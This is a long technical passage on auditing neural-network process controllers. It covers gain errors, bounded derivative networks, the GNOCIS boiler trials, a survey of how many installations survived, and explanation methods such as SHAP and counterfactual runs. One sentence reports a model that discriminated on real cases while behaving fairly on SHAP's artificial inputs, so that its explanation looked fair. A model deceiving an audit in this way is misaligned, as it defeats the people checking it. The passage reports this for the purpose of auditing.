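Real controllers rarely act as abruptly as this. Their objective usually includes a penalty on valve movement, as Pavilion's does. For a single step with error e and a penalty weight λ, the best move is

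move = m·e/(m² + λ)

With λ = 1, the valve in the example closes by only 0.38 at first, and the error grows by about 10% per step, doubling in eight steps. At one step every few minutes, an operator could easily mistake this for an ordinary disturbance. The penalty and a limit on valve speed both slow the growth of the error, but the valve still moves the wrong way.

A network can have the wrong gain and still predict the plant's records almost perfectly. Let u be the valve position and d the feed rate, both measured from their normal values, and let the process obey

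y = 0.5u + 3d

Suppose the operators have always closed the valve by about 2 units for each extra unit of feed. In the records u is then close to −2d, and y is close to 2d. Training produces the model

ŷ = −0.2u + 1.6d

which also gives 2d whenever u = −2d. The prediction error is 0.7 × (u + 2d). If the operators never strayed from their habit by more than 0.1, the error never exceeds 0.07, while the output itself ranges over 20 units. Then the optimiser closes the valve by 10 with the feed steady, and the prediction is wrong by 7.

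Testing the model on held-out months would miss the fault, because the operators had the same habit then. Moving the valve while holding the feed constant would expose it at once, as would comparing the sign of the model's slope with the sign engineers expect. In a nonlinear model, however, the slope has to be checked at every operating point. A model the size of the one at Cedar Bayou has 35 gains to check at each point, and ten levels for each of its seven inputs give ten million points.

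### Ten reasons from a competitor

In 2003 Turner and Guiver, engineers at the rival control-software supplier AspenTech, argued in *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network* that no neural network should be part of a control system that directly affects a plant. They gave ten reasons, some much better supported than others.

| Reason | What supports it in the paper |
|---|---|
| 1. Regions of zero gain are part of the architecture | Mathematical argument |
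| 2. The model's gain can invert | Mathematical argument, no plant incident |
| 3. Networks cannot extrapolate | A plot of plant data with large empty regions |
| 4. A network's slope follows the spread of its training data, not the process gain | One plotted slope from industrial data |
| 5. Networks are not invertible, so calculated moves can be huge | Mathematical argument |
| 6. Every installed network needs suppression or a bypass | One patent |
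| 7. Nobody would accept a valve that behaved like this | Analogy |
| 8. Networks need large amounts of data and expensive tests | Assertion |
| 9. Networks need continual retraining | Assertion |
| 10. Why use an unsuitable technology at all? | Rhetorical question |

The zero gains come from the hidden units. A common unit outputs tanh(x), a curve that is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Far from the training data, most units are on their flat ends, so the slope of the whole network is close to zero. Turner and Guiver conclude that the controller's own gain then becomes infinite, which is true if the controller divides by the model's gain. A model gain of 0.01, for example, turns an error of 2 into a valve move of 200. If the controller penalises movement, the formula above instead gives a move of nearly zero, and the output drifts without correction. These two faults need different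 remedies, so an auditor has to know which kind of optimiser is in use.

The plotted slope in the fourth row is the most useful evidence because it comes from a network with a good fit. The engineers had trained the network until its error on separate test data was at its lowest, yet its slope still rose and fell in a way that no process gain would. This is the same problem as in the invented two-equation example, but on real data.

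Bounds on individual gains do not prevent the problem in the fifth row. Suppose a model has two valves and two outputs, with gains of 1 and 0.9 on the first output and 1 and 0.91 on the second. All four gains look reasonable. But to raise the first output by 1 and leave the second unchanged, the optimiser has to open one valve by 91 units and close the other by 100, because the two valves have almost the same effect. The remedy is less obvious than Turner and Guiver suggest, because in some real processes, such as the distillation column with its reflux and steam, two inputs do have almost the same effect. In that case the model is right, and the optimiser needs a penalty or a limit that stops it from pursuing targets that require too much valve movement.

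### The bounded derivative network

Turner and Guiver's alternative makes the sign of the gain a property of the architecture. In place of tanh it uses the integral of tanh, which is the logarithm of the hyperbolic cosine, together with a direct linear term. For one input and one unit:

y = a·x + b·log(cosh(x))

slope = a + b·tanh(x)

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the slope lies between a − |b| and a + |b|. Turner and Guiver plot the case a = 1.1 and b = 1, where the slope stays between 0.1 and 2.1. With more inputs and units, each gain is a constant plus a weighted sum of tanh terms. Setting each tanh to −1 or 1, whichever makes the gain smallest, gives a lower bound, and doing the opposite gives an upper bound. These bounds depend only on the weights, so they hold for every input, including those far from the data. The training algorithm searches only among weights whose bounds have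 the required sign.

Outside the range of the data, the tanh terms settle at −1 or 1 and the model continues as a straight line with a constant gain, whereas the output of an ordinary tanh network would level off. An auditor can do a short calculation from the weights instead of checking ten million operating points. Recent policies with built-in structure apply the same idea to the controller itself.

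A model gain can have the correct sign and still be too small for safe control. If the true gain is 0.5 and the model gain is 0.1, a controller that divides the error by the model gain would turn an error of 2 into an error of −8. For that kind of controller, the lower bound on the model gain must be more than half the true gain to be safe, so engineers need to know the gain's rough size as well as its sign.

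The constraint is also harmful where the true gain changes sign. In a coal-fired boiler, more air makes the coal burn more completely but also carries more heat up the stack, so boiler efficiency rises with air at first and then falls. A model that allows the gain only one sign cannot represent the best air setting, where the gain is zero.

The published plant evidence for the bounded derivative network is weaker than the mathematical case for it. On data from a polypropylene plant, the model explained 93% of the variation in melt flow index and had a smooth gain curve, but Turner and Guiver give no figure for an ordinary network on the same data. They report more than 30 applications in polymer production and name a polyethylene plant operated by SABIC Europe in Gelsenkirchen, Germany, but the grade changes they plot for this plant are simulated. An IT manager at SABIC reported faster transitions,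 higher throughput and less off-specification material, but the quotation includes no numbers.

Turner and Guiver had a product to sell, Aspen Apollo, which was built around the bounded derivative network. That commercial motive is a reason to discount the claim that nobody should use neural networks for control, but it doesn't affect the calculation of the bounds, which anyone can repeat. AspenTech had been less hostile to the technology five years earlier, when *Applying neural networks* (Guiver and Neelakantan, 1998) offered readers of a trade magazine practical guidelines for successful applications.

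### Pavilion's gain constraints

Pavilion had already recognised the problem. Hartman (2000), in *Training Feedforward Neural Networks with Gain Constraints*, published a training method that Piche and colleagues had cited as a recent addition to their tools. The patent abstract *Method and apparatus for training a system model with gain constraints* describes a procedure of this kind. The user sets bounds on each gain, and training minimises a combination of two objectives, one for the fit to the data and one for keeping the gains inside their bounds. In simplified form:

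total = prediction error + μ × (amount by which gains break their bounds)

where μ sets the weight of the constraint. In the invented example, an engineer who knows that the valve raises the output could require a gain of at least 0.3. Training can then reach ŷ = 0.3u + 2.6d. This model also gives 2d when u = −2d, so it fits the records just as well as the faulty one, and with it the controller settles. The data could not distinguish between the two models, and the engineer's knowledge could.

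Turner and Guiver object that Hartman's algorithm checks the gains only at a very small sample of the possible inputs and does not guarantee them in between. The objection is sound for a nonlinear network. A related patent, also titled *Method and apparatus for training a system model with gain constraints*, describes training the model with a nonlinear optimiser that treats the bounds as formal constraints instead of a penalty. This prevents the training from violating a bound to get a better fit, but it does not by itself extend the check to unsampled points.

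As a further safeguard, Pavilion's controller bounds the initial and final gains while it is running. The bounds apply wherever the plant is operating, and if both end gains are positive, linear interpolation keeps every gain between them positive. Piche and colleagues say that such bounds can guarantee how the model extrapolates. However, the final input of a grade change comes from a steady-state calculation with the network, and bounding the gain at that input does not correct an error in the input itself. An auditor of such a controller would check both the bounds and the calculated final input.

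Turner and Guiver see the need for so much protection as proof of their case, comparing the controller to a driver nobody would ride with. But their own network also works by bounding the gain. The practical difference is where the bound is applied and how easily someone else can verify it.

Both safeguards depend on the model having a gain that engineers can inspect. Hansen and Badavas's *Method and apparatus for providing multivariable nonlinear control*, a patent from the control company Foxboro filed in 1994, has a neural network set the valves directly. They object that MPC with a neural model needs a long calculation at every step and handles unmeasured disturbances poorly. They train one network on plant history to predict the outputs, then use it to find how long a small valve change takes to have its greatest effect on each output. A second network learns which valve position went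 with the current measurements and the outputs after those delays. In operation, the engineer's set point replaces the later output, and the second network returns a valve position.

If operators have always closed the valve when the feed rose, the second network learns that habit too. An auditor could estimate the direction of its response by changing the set point slightly and watching the valve position. The patent describes stable control with little overshoot but reports no plant results.

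### The Newcastle investigation

*Industrial application of neural networks* (Lennox, Montague and colleagues, 2001) gives a broader and less commercial assessment. It summarises a two-year investigation by the University of Newcastle upon Tyne, the computer services company EDS and 24 international companies based in the UK. *Neural networks in process plant modelling and control* (Turner, Montague and Morris, 1994) describes the university's earlier programme with the chemical company ICI to install industrial neural networks. A review of safety-related neural networks for Britain's Health and Safety Executive also appeared in 2001.

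The programme covered both monitoring and control, and errors would have different consequences in its two main examples. In a vitrification process, which turns material into glass, a network detected faults, so an error would mean a missed fault or a false alarm. In a gasoline engine, a network served as the model for predictive control, so a wrong gain would affect the engine directly. An engine test is useful evidence for the method, but an engine settles in seconds and a test bench allows many experiments, whereas a reactor may need hours to settle and its owner will permit few experiments.

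Lennox and colleagues found that neural networks can improve industrial monitoring and control, but that the size of the improvement depends on the problem and that in many applications a network may not be justified. They also list practical difficulties they met. Their conclusion is more moderate than either vendor's, and they had less to gain from a sale. Their findings suggest that any audit should ask whether a simpler controller would have done nearly as well, because the plant could then avoid the opacity altogether.

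### GNOCIS on a 500-megawatt boiler

The best-documented closed-loop case with figures from a source other than a software vendor is GNOCIS, the Generic NOx Control Intelligent System for coal-fired boilers. Reducing NOx (nitrogen oxides, a regulated pollutant) in the furnace tends to leave more unburnt carbon in the ash, so operators have to balance emissions against efficiency. *GNOCIS an update of the generic NOx control intelligent system* describes the core of the system as an adaptive neural network model of how a boiler forms NOx. An optimiser uses the model to find better set points for the ordinary control loops.

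*GNOCIS a Tool for Continuous Combustion Optimization of Utility Boilers* (Menzies, Sorge and Stallings, 1996) describes how the developers built the model at Gaston Unit 4, a 270-megawatt boiler in Alabama. They selected about 100 of the more than 1,000 quantities that the control system recorded, and trained mainly on the latest three or four months of normal operation. They also occasionally ran the boiler away from its usual settings to widen the range of the data, and generally added the results of GNOCIS tests to the training data for later models. Such tests, which the two-equation example lacked, vary the settings in ways that the operators' habits would not.

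The operator could approve each recommendation or let the system apply them automatically, and could remove any variable from the optimisation. At the second development site, Kingsnorth in England, the developers tested the model on operating periods left out of the training data. They also asked the station's efficiency engineer and a combustion expert what advice an operator should have received in those periods, and compared their answers with the system's advice. This comparison tests the direction of a recommended move, which an average prediction error does not.

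The largest trial took place at Hammond Unit 4, a 500-megawatt boiler in Georgia. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Demonstration of advanced combustion NOx control techniques for a wall-fired boiler* (2001), new burners and additional air ports together cut NOx by 68%. GNOCIS cut NOx by a further 10–15% and also improved the heat rate, the fuel energy needed per unit of electricity. Most of the NOx reduction came from the hardware, which left 32 kg of every original 100 kg. GNOCIS lowered this to 27–29 kg, if the further reduction applies to the emissions that remained.

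The department introduced the technologies one after another and used statistical analysis to separate their effects, so these figures are more informative than a before-and-after comparison. They are not fully independent, because Southern Company Services carried out the tests, and both Southern Company and the department had helped fund the development of GNOCIS. However, neither depended on software sales, and the figures are modest compared with later marketing. The trade magazine Modern Power Systems, for example, reported a potential reduction of up to 45% for a successor, GNOCIS Plus, at the Mawan power station in China.

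*Advanced Optimisation* (Turner and Mayes, 2005), a report by the power company E.ON UK, describes the internal workings of the system at Hammond. This Turner is not the one from AspenTech. The system's neural network came from Pavilion. An on-line correction adjusted the network's predictions for current errors, and newer versions of GNOCIS replaced this correction with on-line retraining. As with Conradie's adaptive controllers, a network that retrains during operation can differ from the one the auditor examined.

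As a small demonstration, Turner and Mayes also gave an optimiser a simple formula for NOx with three inputs, two of which it could adjust. It moved them from 340 and 245 to 100 and 50, the lowest values allowed. They add that the best settings often lie on a limit. The limits therefore determine where the plant runs, and an auditor should know who chose each one and why.

Some limits must protect quantities that the original objective left out. On boilers with tilting burners, pointing the burners downwards generally reduces both NOx and unburnt carbon, but it can also cool the steam and make the station less efficient. The developers added steam temperature to GNOCIS, and the newer models raise the burners again when the steam becomes too cool. More air can also carry more dust past the filters, and a constraint on dust emissions corrects this. Engineers identified both side effects from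 their knowledge of the boiler. When several optimisers run on one unit, Turner and Mayes recommend regularly checking which optimiser controls which setting, so that no two drive the same variable towards different values.

### How many installations survived

Published success stories usually end when the project does, but the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body for electricity companies, looked at what happened afterwards. Its report *Power Plant Optimization Industry Experience* (2005) covers software for optimising power stations, most of it based on neural networks. American utilities had installed this software on about 280–300 coal-fired units, but only 100–130 of those systems were still running.

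| Product | Installations | Still in use in 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Ultramax (not a neural network) | about 65 | none |
| GNOCIS | about 20 | one |
| Pavilion | not stated | about half |
| NeuCo and Pegasus | about 100 and 70, according to the suppliers | 50–70% |

These are estimates from contacts with 15 utilities that owned about 100 of the units, not a full count. The GNOCIS figure is still striking, because EPRI had helped pay for its development and had no reason to understate its success.

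Many stations switched the systems off because new regulations had forced them to install equipment that removes NOx after combustion, so the systems no longer served their original purpose. Other stations had changed their coal or replaced a heat exchanger, and the model needed recalibration, which usually required the supplier and extra money. Some suppliers no longer existed. At several plants, the one engineer who looked after the system moved to another job, as at Kingston Unit 9 in Tennessee, where a successful GNOCIS project ended when its champion left. The reported reasons for switching the systems off do not include safety failures.

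Changes of coal and equipment matter most for an audit. After such a change, the network still models the boiler as it was before, and the controller keeps optimising with that model until someone recalibrates it or switches it off. EPRI puts a typical first installation at $400,000 and upkeep at $20,000–40,000 a year for a support contract, plus 10–20% of one plant performance engineer's time, with more time needed after a large change. An auditor can ask for the support contract, the engineer's name and the date of the last recalibration.

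The survey also helps explain why the reported benefits varied so much. EPRI gives NOx reductions of 5–35%, but those above 25% often came from poorly tuned boilers, where ordinary tuning could have achieved much of the same reduction. The conventional loops in the Stellenbosch distillation experiment raised a similar doubt about how much of the benefit came from neural-network control.

### Lessons with evidence and lessons without

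The evidence on maintenance is the broadest, because the survey covers many plants and several suppliers. The survey concerns boilers, though, and a polymer reactor's owner who earns money from every faster grade change may have more reason to keep the model up to date.

GNOCIS at Gaston began in advisory mode, with operators approving each recommendation, and later moved to closed loop. During that first phase, a person who knows which way a valve should move can refuse a recommendation with the wrong sign, and the refusals give the auditor a list of places to examine. But all the Ultramax installations remained in advisory mode, and EPRI reports that each stopped operating as soon as the plant's engineers stopped using it. All the surviving systems ran in closed loop. Advisory mode is therefore a sensible way to start, if it has a planned end and a stated test for moving to closed loop,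 but a poor permanent arrangement. The reports contain no count of accidents or upsets that advisory mode prevented.

The case for constraining known gains is mainly mathematical. Two competing suppliers adopted such constraints in products that ran on dozens of plants, which shows the constraints are practical, but neither published a comparison of the same plant with and without them. When engineers know the sign of a gain from physics, imposing it takes little effort, and the plant's records alone may not be enough to determine it.

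The case for detecting extrapolation also rests on argument and on a single plot of plant data from Turner and Guiver. The plot shows an optimiser's planned move passing through a region where the plant had never operated, although each variable stayed within its usual range. Checking each range separately would miss this. In the two-equation example, a valve position of −10 and a normal feed rate had each occurred many times, but never together. The quantity u + 2d had always stayed within 0.1 of zero, and the optimiser's move takes it to −10, a hundred times further. A check on combinations of variables catches the move before it reaches the valve, and the controller can then fall back on a linear model. The patent that Turner and Guiver cite in their sixth reason describes a similar method, which gives an alternative model more weight as the network extrapolates. Such a fallback is normal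 engineering in a chemical plant, where valves, pumps and sensors all have backups, though Turner and Guiver present it as an admission of weakness.

Several other lessons in these reports have no data behind them. Turner and Guiver cite no accident to support their rule that a network should never directly control a plant, and the rule conflicts with the two years at Cedar Bayou and with the boilers still running in 2005. EPRI states that most carefully evaluated projects paid for themselves within three to four years, but gives no accounts that would let a reader check this. Its advice to secure commitment from management comes largely from companies that succeeded, and it did not look as closely at committed companies that failed. Some operators blamed the optimisers for increased slag in the furnace, in most cases without proof. EPRI replies that optimisation can cause or reduce slagging,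 depending on how well it is formulated. A plant could test the operators' claim by alternating weeks with the optimiser on and off, with the same coal and load, and measuring the deposits.

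## Experiments that measure what drives a controller's actions

A policy that sets the valves directly has no process gains to check, but an auditor can still test it by feeding it a set of measurements, recording its action, then changing one measurement and recording the action again. These tests need only the controller file, so they do not affect the plant.

### Perturbation tests and gradients

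An invented compressor controller shows how the tests work. Its first input, p, is how far the air pressure has fallen below its target, in tenths of a bar. Its second input, d, is the forecast rise in air demand, in cubic metres a minute. The controller sets the compressor's load u, in per cent:

u = 40 + 20p + 15d, up to a maximum of 100

The auditor does not know this formula and sees only the inputs and outputs.

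Suppose the compressor ran at full load one morning when p and d were both 2. In a perturbation test, the auditor resets one input to its normal value of zero and keeps the other unchanged. The load drops from 100 to 70 without the pressure shortfall, and to 80 without the extra demand. The two drops total 50, although the load was 60 above its normal value of 40, because the cap at 100 reduces each measured drop. A sweep gives more information by varying one input over a range. As p rises from 0 to 2 with d held at 2, the load climbs from 70, reaches 100 at p = 1.5 and stays there.

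The sweep also shows that the controller would have acted differently if the shortfall had been below 0.15 bar. With twenty inputs, finding the nearest state that changes the controller's action becomes a search problem. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied methods of this kind only in simplified environments such as grid puzzles and Atari video games.

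The gradient is the slope of the action with respect to each input, and software can calculate it exactly from the weights. At p = 1 and d = 1, the slopes are 20 and 15. At p = 2 and d = 2, both are zero, because a small change in either input leaves the load at its maximum. An auditor who looked only at the gradient would conclude that pressure had no influence that morning.

Gradients also depend on units. A slope of 20 per tenth of a bar is a slope of 200 per bar, so ranking inputs by their gradients means little until the inputs are on a common scale, such as a fraction of their normal range. Researchers often average the absolute value of the gradient over many states, which discards the sign. A controller that raised the load when the pressure was too high could then get the same score as a correct one, so the sign needs a separate check, as it does for the gain of a process model.

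### Shapley values

Resetting the inputs one at a time left 10 points of load unexplained. Shapley values share out the whole difference. Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the payoff of a joint venture among its participants. Here the inputs are the participants and the action is the payoff. For input i,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. There are n inputs, |S| of them in S, and v(S) is the controller's action when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest have their normal values. The last bracket is the change in action when input i is added to S. The factorials make φᵢ the average of that change over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

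| Inputs at their actual values | Compressor load, % |
|---|---|
| None | 40 |
| Pressure only | 80 |
| Forecast only | 70 |
| Both | 100 |

Two inputs can join in two orders, so each order has a weight of one half:

pressure: ½ × [(80 − 40) + (100 − 70)] = 35

forecast: ½ × [(70 − 40) + (100 − 80)] = 25

The two scores add up to 60, the full difference from normal, but they depend on what counts as normal. If the pressure usually sits 0.1 bar below target, the normal state has p = 1 and a load of 60. The same calculation gives pressure a score of 15 and the forecast a score of 25. The ranking is reversed, although the controller and its action that morning are the same.

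Twenty inputs have about a million subsets, so practical tools approximate the sum. The best known is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017. A network cannot run with an input missing, so SHAP replaces each missing input with values from a background collection of states and averages the resulting actions.

SHAP scores can also explain an optimiser's recommendations. Darm, Alpturk and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation*, wanted to show operators how 22 inputs affected the recommended settings of a high-pressure grinding roll, which crushes ore. Rerunning the optimiser for every combination of inputs would be slow, so they used the fact that the objective's slope is zero at an optimum to calculate how the best setting shifts when an input changes. Their scores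 correlated above 0.99 with those from a standard SHAP method and were more than 40 times faster to calculate.

### A compressed-air system in a tool factory

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) applies all three techniques to a policy for the compressed air system of a toolmaking factory. Two variable-speed compressors and one fixed-speed compressor, each rated at 30 kW, supply tanks and pipes that hold about 5 m³. The policy receives the pressure, a forecast of air demand and the current load of each compressor. It returns set points, which ordinary lower-level controllers carry out.

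Bezold and colleagues trained and tested the policy only in a simulator. They took the simulator's parameters from factory measurements and tested the policy against the factory's recorded demand. On one representative day, it used about 4% less energy than the installed industrial controller because it held a lower average pressure, and the pressure stayed below the technical limit of 8 bar. If the figure for the installed controller came from the factory's meters, a 4% error in the simulated power would be enough to produce the saving. The recorded demand was also fixed, whereas in a real system less air would leak at the lower pressure and some tools might slow down.

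In the perturbation tests, the researchers held the pressure at five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and varied the forecast from zero to three times the capacity of the largest compressor. At the lower pressures, compressor output rose with the forecast, smoothly in a version with one compressor and in steps in a version with three, as the policy started more compressors. Several of the pressures were above the limit, which is useful because a working policy rarely reaches such states. The network also includes a memory unit, so its action can depend on earlier measurements, and repeat tests should also fix the memory's contents.

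Pressure ranked first in every configuration when the gradients were averaged over 800 random states, and the first forecast value usually ranked second. For SHAP, the researchers used 1,024 random background states and explained 120 others. They examined the scores as averages over all states, as plots of each input's score against its value, and in nine single cases that combined low, normal and high pressure with low, medium and high forecast demand. Low pressure raised the output, as did a high forecast, while high pressure lowered it.

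In a version with three compressors and three forecast values, SHAP ranked the load of the first compressor above the first forecast value, while the gradients ranked them the other way round. The SHAP scores also added up the effects on all compressors, so an input that moved 20% of load from one machine to another would score zero. The low scores for the compressor loads are therefore weak evidence that the policy ignores them.

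Bezold and colleagues also explained a policy after only five training iterations, and SHAP ranked the first compressor's load highest. They conclude that attributions are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well. This rule could mislead an auditor, because the odd ranking may have described the undertrained policy correctly. An auditor who sets aside odd results can't use the test to find bad controllers.

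They report that the policy anticipates demand and has internalised the pressure limits. The policy does respond to the forecast, but the forecast covers only the next 5 to 25 seconds. If demand exceeds supply by 5 m³ of atmospheric air a minute, the pressure in a 5 m³ system falls by about 0.08 bar in 5 seconds and 0.4 bar in 25, so the shortest forecast adds little to a good pressure reading.

SHAP can show that the trained policy raises output when pressure falls, but an auditor would need the training code to find out why it learned to. The published reward subtracts the cost of energy, a penalty for pressure above a reference value and a penalty for frequent switching, but it has no term for pressure that is too low. Under this formula, a policy that switched everything off would earn close to the maximum reward. Either the formula is incomplete or the simulator contains another rule,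 such as ending a run at low pressure.

### Forcing a different action

An auditor can also explain an action by its consequences. In a counterfactual run, the auditor starts the simulator in the state of interest, forces a different action for a while, returns control to the policy and compares the outcome with the original run.

In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system of language models that sets up such runs from questions in plain English. They tested it on a simulated quadruple tank, a standard benchmark in which two pumps feed four connected tanks and the policy has to keep the levels in the two lower tanks at their set points. Each pump affects both lower tanks. About 4,000 seconds into one run, after a change of set point, the level in tank 1 initially moved in the wrong direction.

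An engineer might ask why the controller did not prevent the wrong-way movement in tank 1. Kim and colleagues forced the opposite pump moves for 200 seconds. The movement in tank 1 eased at once, but the wrong-way movement in tank 2 grew, and overall control became worse. In the simulator, then, allowing the wrong-way movement in tank 1 gave better control of the two tanks together. The run does not show that training favoured this behaviour for that reason, and its results would reflect any error in the simulator used to train the policy.

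Users can ask for three kinds of alternative. They can fix the pump voltages, describe a style such as "more conservative", or propose another control rule. For a change of style, the system recalculates each action a from the policy's original one:

new a(t) = new a(t − 1) + α × [original a(t) − new a(t − 1)]

If the policy raises the requested voltage from 4 to 8 and keeps it there, α = 0.3 gives an applied voltage of 5.2, then 6.04, and so on towards 8. With α = 1.5, the applied voltage jumps to 10, drops to 7 and then rises to 8.5.

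The policy did better than fixed voltages of 2.5 and 7.5, and better than an on–off controller that switched each pump between 1 and 8, but neither is a strong baseline. The system rejects requests for a PID controller or MPC, the alternatives a plant engineer would most want to see.

Kim and colleagues measured how well the system understood questions by having it match 90 examples to the right type of explanation. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, given a few examples, was right 97.5% of the time over ten repetitions, and the smallest model they tried was right 88.7% of the time. The language model has to write code for new control rules, and this code can fail to run or do something other than what the user asked. One generated rule, for instance, failed to keep a pump at its maximum whenever a level was low. A second model checked the resulting behaviour and a third suggested corrections, which clearly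 reduced the number of failures over ten requests, repeated seven times.

The explanations had a much weaker test, because the researchers judged their quality by reading them. The explaining model's instructions also require it to relate each result to the physics of the tanks, so it will produce a physical account of any scores it receives. It did this with faulty scores caused by an error in the researchers' SHAP code, and a reader could not have detected the error from the explanations. Correcting it later changed the scores and the accompanying text slightly, but not the researchers' conclusions.

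### Correlated sensors

Many plant measurements move together. Suppose a vessel has two pressure gauges, A and B, that always show the same shortfall. One controller uses only gauge A and adds 20A to the load. Another uses both and adds 10A + 10B. The two controllers act identically in every plant record, and both add 40 when the gauges show a shortfall of 2. But if gauge A fails and shows a shortfall of zero while B still shows 2, the first controller adds nothing and the second adds 20.

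The interventional version of the Shapley value changes each gauge separately. It gives A and B scores of 40 and 0 for the first controller and 20 and 20 for the second. The conditional version uses the known reading to infer the unknown one. Gauge B reveals everything about gauge A, so the scores are 20 and 20 for both controllers. An auditor who read these scores as evidence of redundancy would be wrong about the first controller. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) warns that two highly correlated inputs may get similar conditional scores even if the model depends on only one.

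The conditional scores also depend on which inputs the auditor lists. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) shows this for a duplicated input. In the compressor example, pressure scored 35 and the forecast 25. If the auditor lists a second, identical pressure gauge, each gauge scores 18.3 and the forecast 23.3. The forecast now has the highest score, although the controller's behavior has not changed.

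Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the interventional and conditional versions suit different questions. They used both to rank the inputs of a loan-scoring model, then reset the inputs in each order. Following the interventional ranking reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. But the conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated drug response. Other researchers still disagree about which version should be the default, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). The interventional version suits an audit better, because an audit examines one particular controller and what happens when one of its sensors fails.

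A third version uses knowledge of cause and effect. In *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021) compared it with standard SHAP on a learned controller that moved a lever with a real robot arm. The controller's inputs included the joint angles and the distance from the gripper to the lever, which carry overlapping information. For the same push, standard SHAP gave more credit to the distance, while the causal version gave more to the joint angles. The researchers argue that the causal result agrees better with human intuition. Feeding the controller a false joint angle, and then a false distance, would show more directly how much its action depends on each.

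### States that cannot occur

Changing one input while holding the others fixed can create a state that no plant could be in. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, a person who has never married but is a husband. In a vessel of boiling pure liquid, pressure determines temperature, so raising the temperature input alone creates an impossible state. The network has never trained on such a state and may respond arbitrarily, yet SHAP averages that response into the score for a normal state. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, point out that earlier applications of SHAP to reinforcement learning assumed independent inputs without saying so.

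It also makes deception possible. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model discriminated illegally on real cases but behaved differently on the artificial combinations of inputs that SHAP generates, so the explanation made it look fair. A plant that accepts a supplier's explanations should at least choose the background states itself.

The usual remedy is to draw the missing values only from states compatible with the known ones. This removes the impossible states but, like the conditional version, tends to credit inputs the controller doesn't use. It is also difficult to estimate which values are compatible when there are many continuous measurements, and a common method is to train another network to do it. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* argues that the scores then no longer explain the original model.

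A safety audit should still include some physically impossible states, because sensor faults can make them appear in the controller's inputs. For example, two thermometers at the same point in a vessel can disagree when one breaks, and the controller acts on those readings. Auditors should report tests with disagreeing sensors separately, so that they can base the explanation of normal operation only on states from plant records or the simulator.

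### Plausible explanations and how to test them

A plausible explanation can be false despite all these precautions. The clearest evidence comes from *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), a study of saliency maps for networks that play video games. These maps colour the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. In Breakout, a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks and benefits from opening a tunnel through it. The maps highlighted the tunnel, and a popular explanation was that the network had learned to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues tested this by moving the tunnel sideways and mirroring the scene. If the explanation were right, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel with similar strength, but it did not.

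In another game, Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score. When the researchers falsified the score in four ways, the network's performance fell by different amounts but the highlighting stayed much the same, so the highlighting could not explain how the network used the score. The researchers also collected 46 claims from 11 papers that used such maps to explain learned behaviour. Only three claims came with further experimental evidence.

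Games with images differ from plants with a few dozen sensors, and SHAP differs from a saliency map. Plant engineers also know more about the physics than game researchers know about a network's strategy, but that knowledge makes it easy to accept an explanation because it fits what they expect. Pressure should matter to a compressor controller, so engineers will quickly believe a high score for pressure, even if the calculation is wrong.

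Atrey and colleagues recommend stating an explanation so that an experiment could refute it. It should name the input that matters, what the network has learned from it and the resulting behaviour. For the compressed-air policy, the explanation could be that the forecast has a high score because the policy has learned to raise output before demand rises, which makes the pressure dip less. An auditor could test this by running the simulator three times with the same demand, using the correct forecast, the forecast frozen at its average and the forecast delayed by a minute. If the dips are equally deep in all three runs, the explanation is wrong, despite the forecast's high score.

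A second check is to compare the learned controller with a conventional one. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026), a study of high-speed air flow over surfaces, treats it as evidence of physical grounding if a learned policy reproduces the logic of a classical controller with explicit gains and delays. This evidence covers only the conditions in which the two controllers agree. Even this comparison is difficult in the compressed-air study, because the installed controller's logic is proprietary.

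### From influence to safety

An input can determine a controller's action without affecting how well the controller performs. Beechey and colleagues describe a traveller who turns left on seeing a road sign and right otherwise, when both routes are equally short. The sign gets a high score for its influence on the decision but has no effect on the journey time. In a plant with two identical pumps, the input that decides which one starts would also score highly without affecting performance. Conversely, an input may rarely change the action but still prevent the one move that would break a limit, and an average over 120 states can easily hide that effect.

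Scoring the outcome deals with this better than scoring the action. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula but defines v(S) as the expected return when the policy can see only the inputs in S at the state under study. However, the return mixes safety with profit, so an auditor would do better to score a safety quantity directly. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) does this for a medical policy by setting to zero all the weights leading from one input and calculating how much the patient's probability of survival falls.

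To run the same experiment on the compressed-air policy, an auditor would disconnect the forecast and count how often the simulated pressure leaves its permitted range. If, to use invented numbers, this happened on 2 of 1,000 simulated days with the forecast and on 90 of 1,000 without it, the auditor would have good evidence that the policy depends on the forecast, and would also know that losing the forecast signal is a hazard. If the plant relies on a low-pressure alarm and a standby compressor to recover, the compressor has to restore the pressure before the tools stop working. With the 5 m³ system and the shortfall assumed earlier, the pressure falls by 1 bar in one minute.

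## Experiments that replace a controller with readable rules

An attribution score measures how much an input influenced an action, but doesn't give the rule that connects them. To get a rule, the auditor can fit a surrogate, a simpler, readable model that imitates the controller. Most surrogates are decision trees or short formulas. For example, a tree for a reactor's cooling valve might include two branches for temperatures above 182 °C: open the valve fully if the temperature is rising by more than 0.5 °C a minute, and open it halfway if it is rising more slowly.

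### How to build a surrogate

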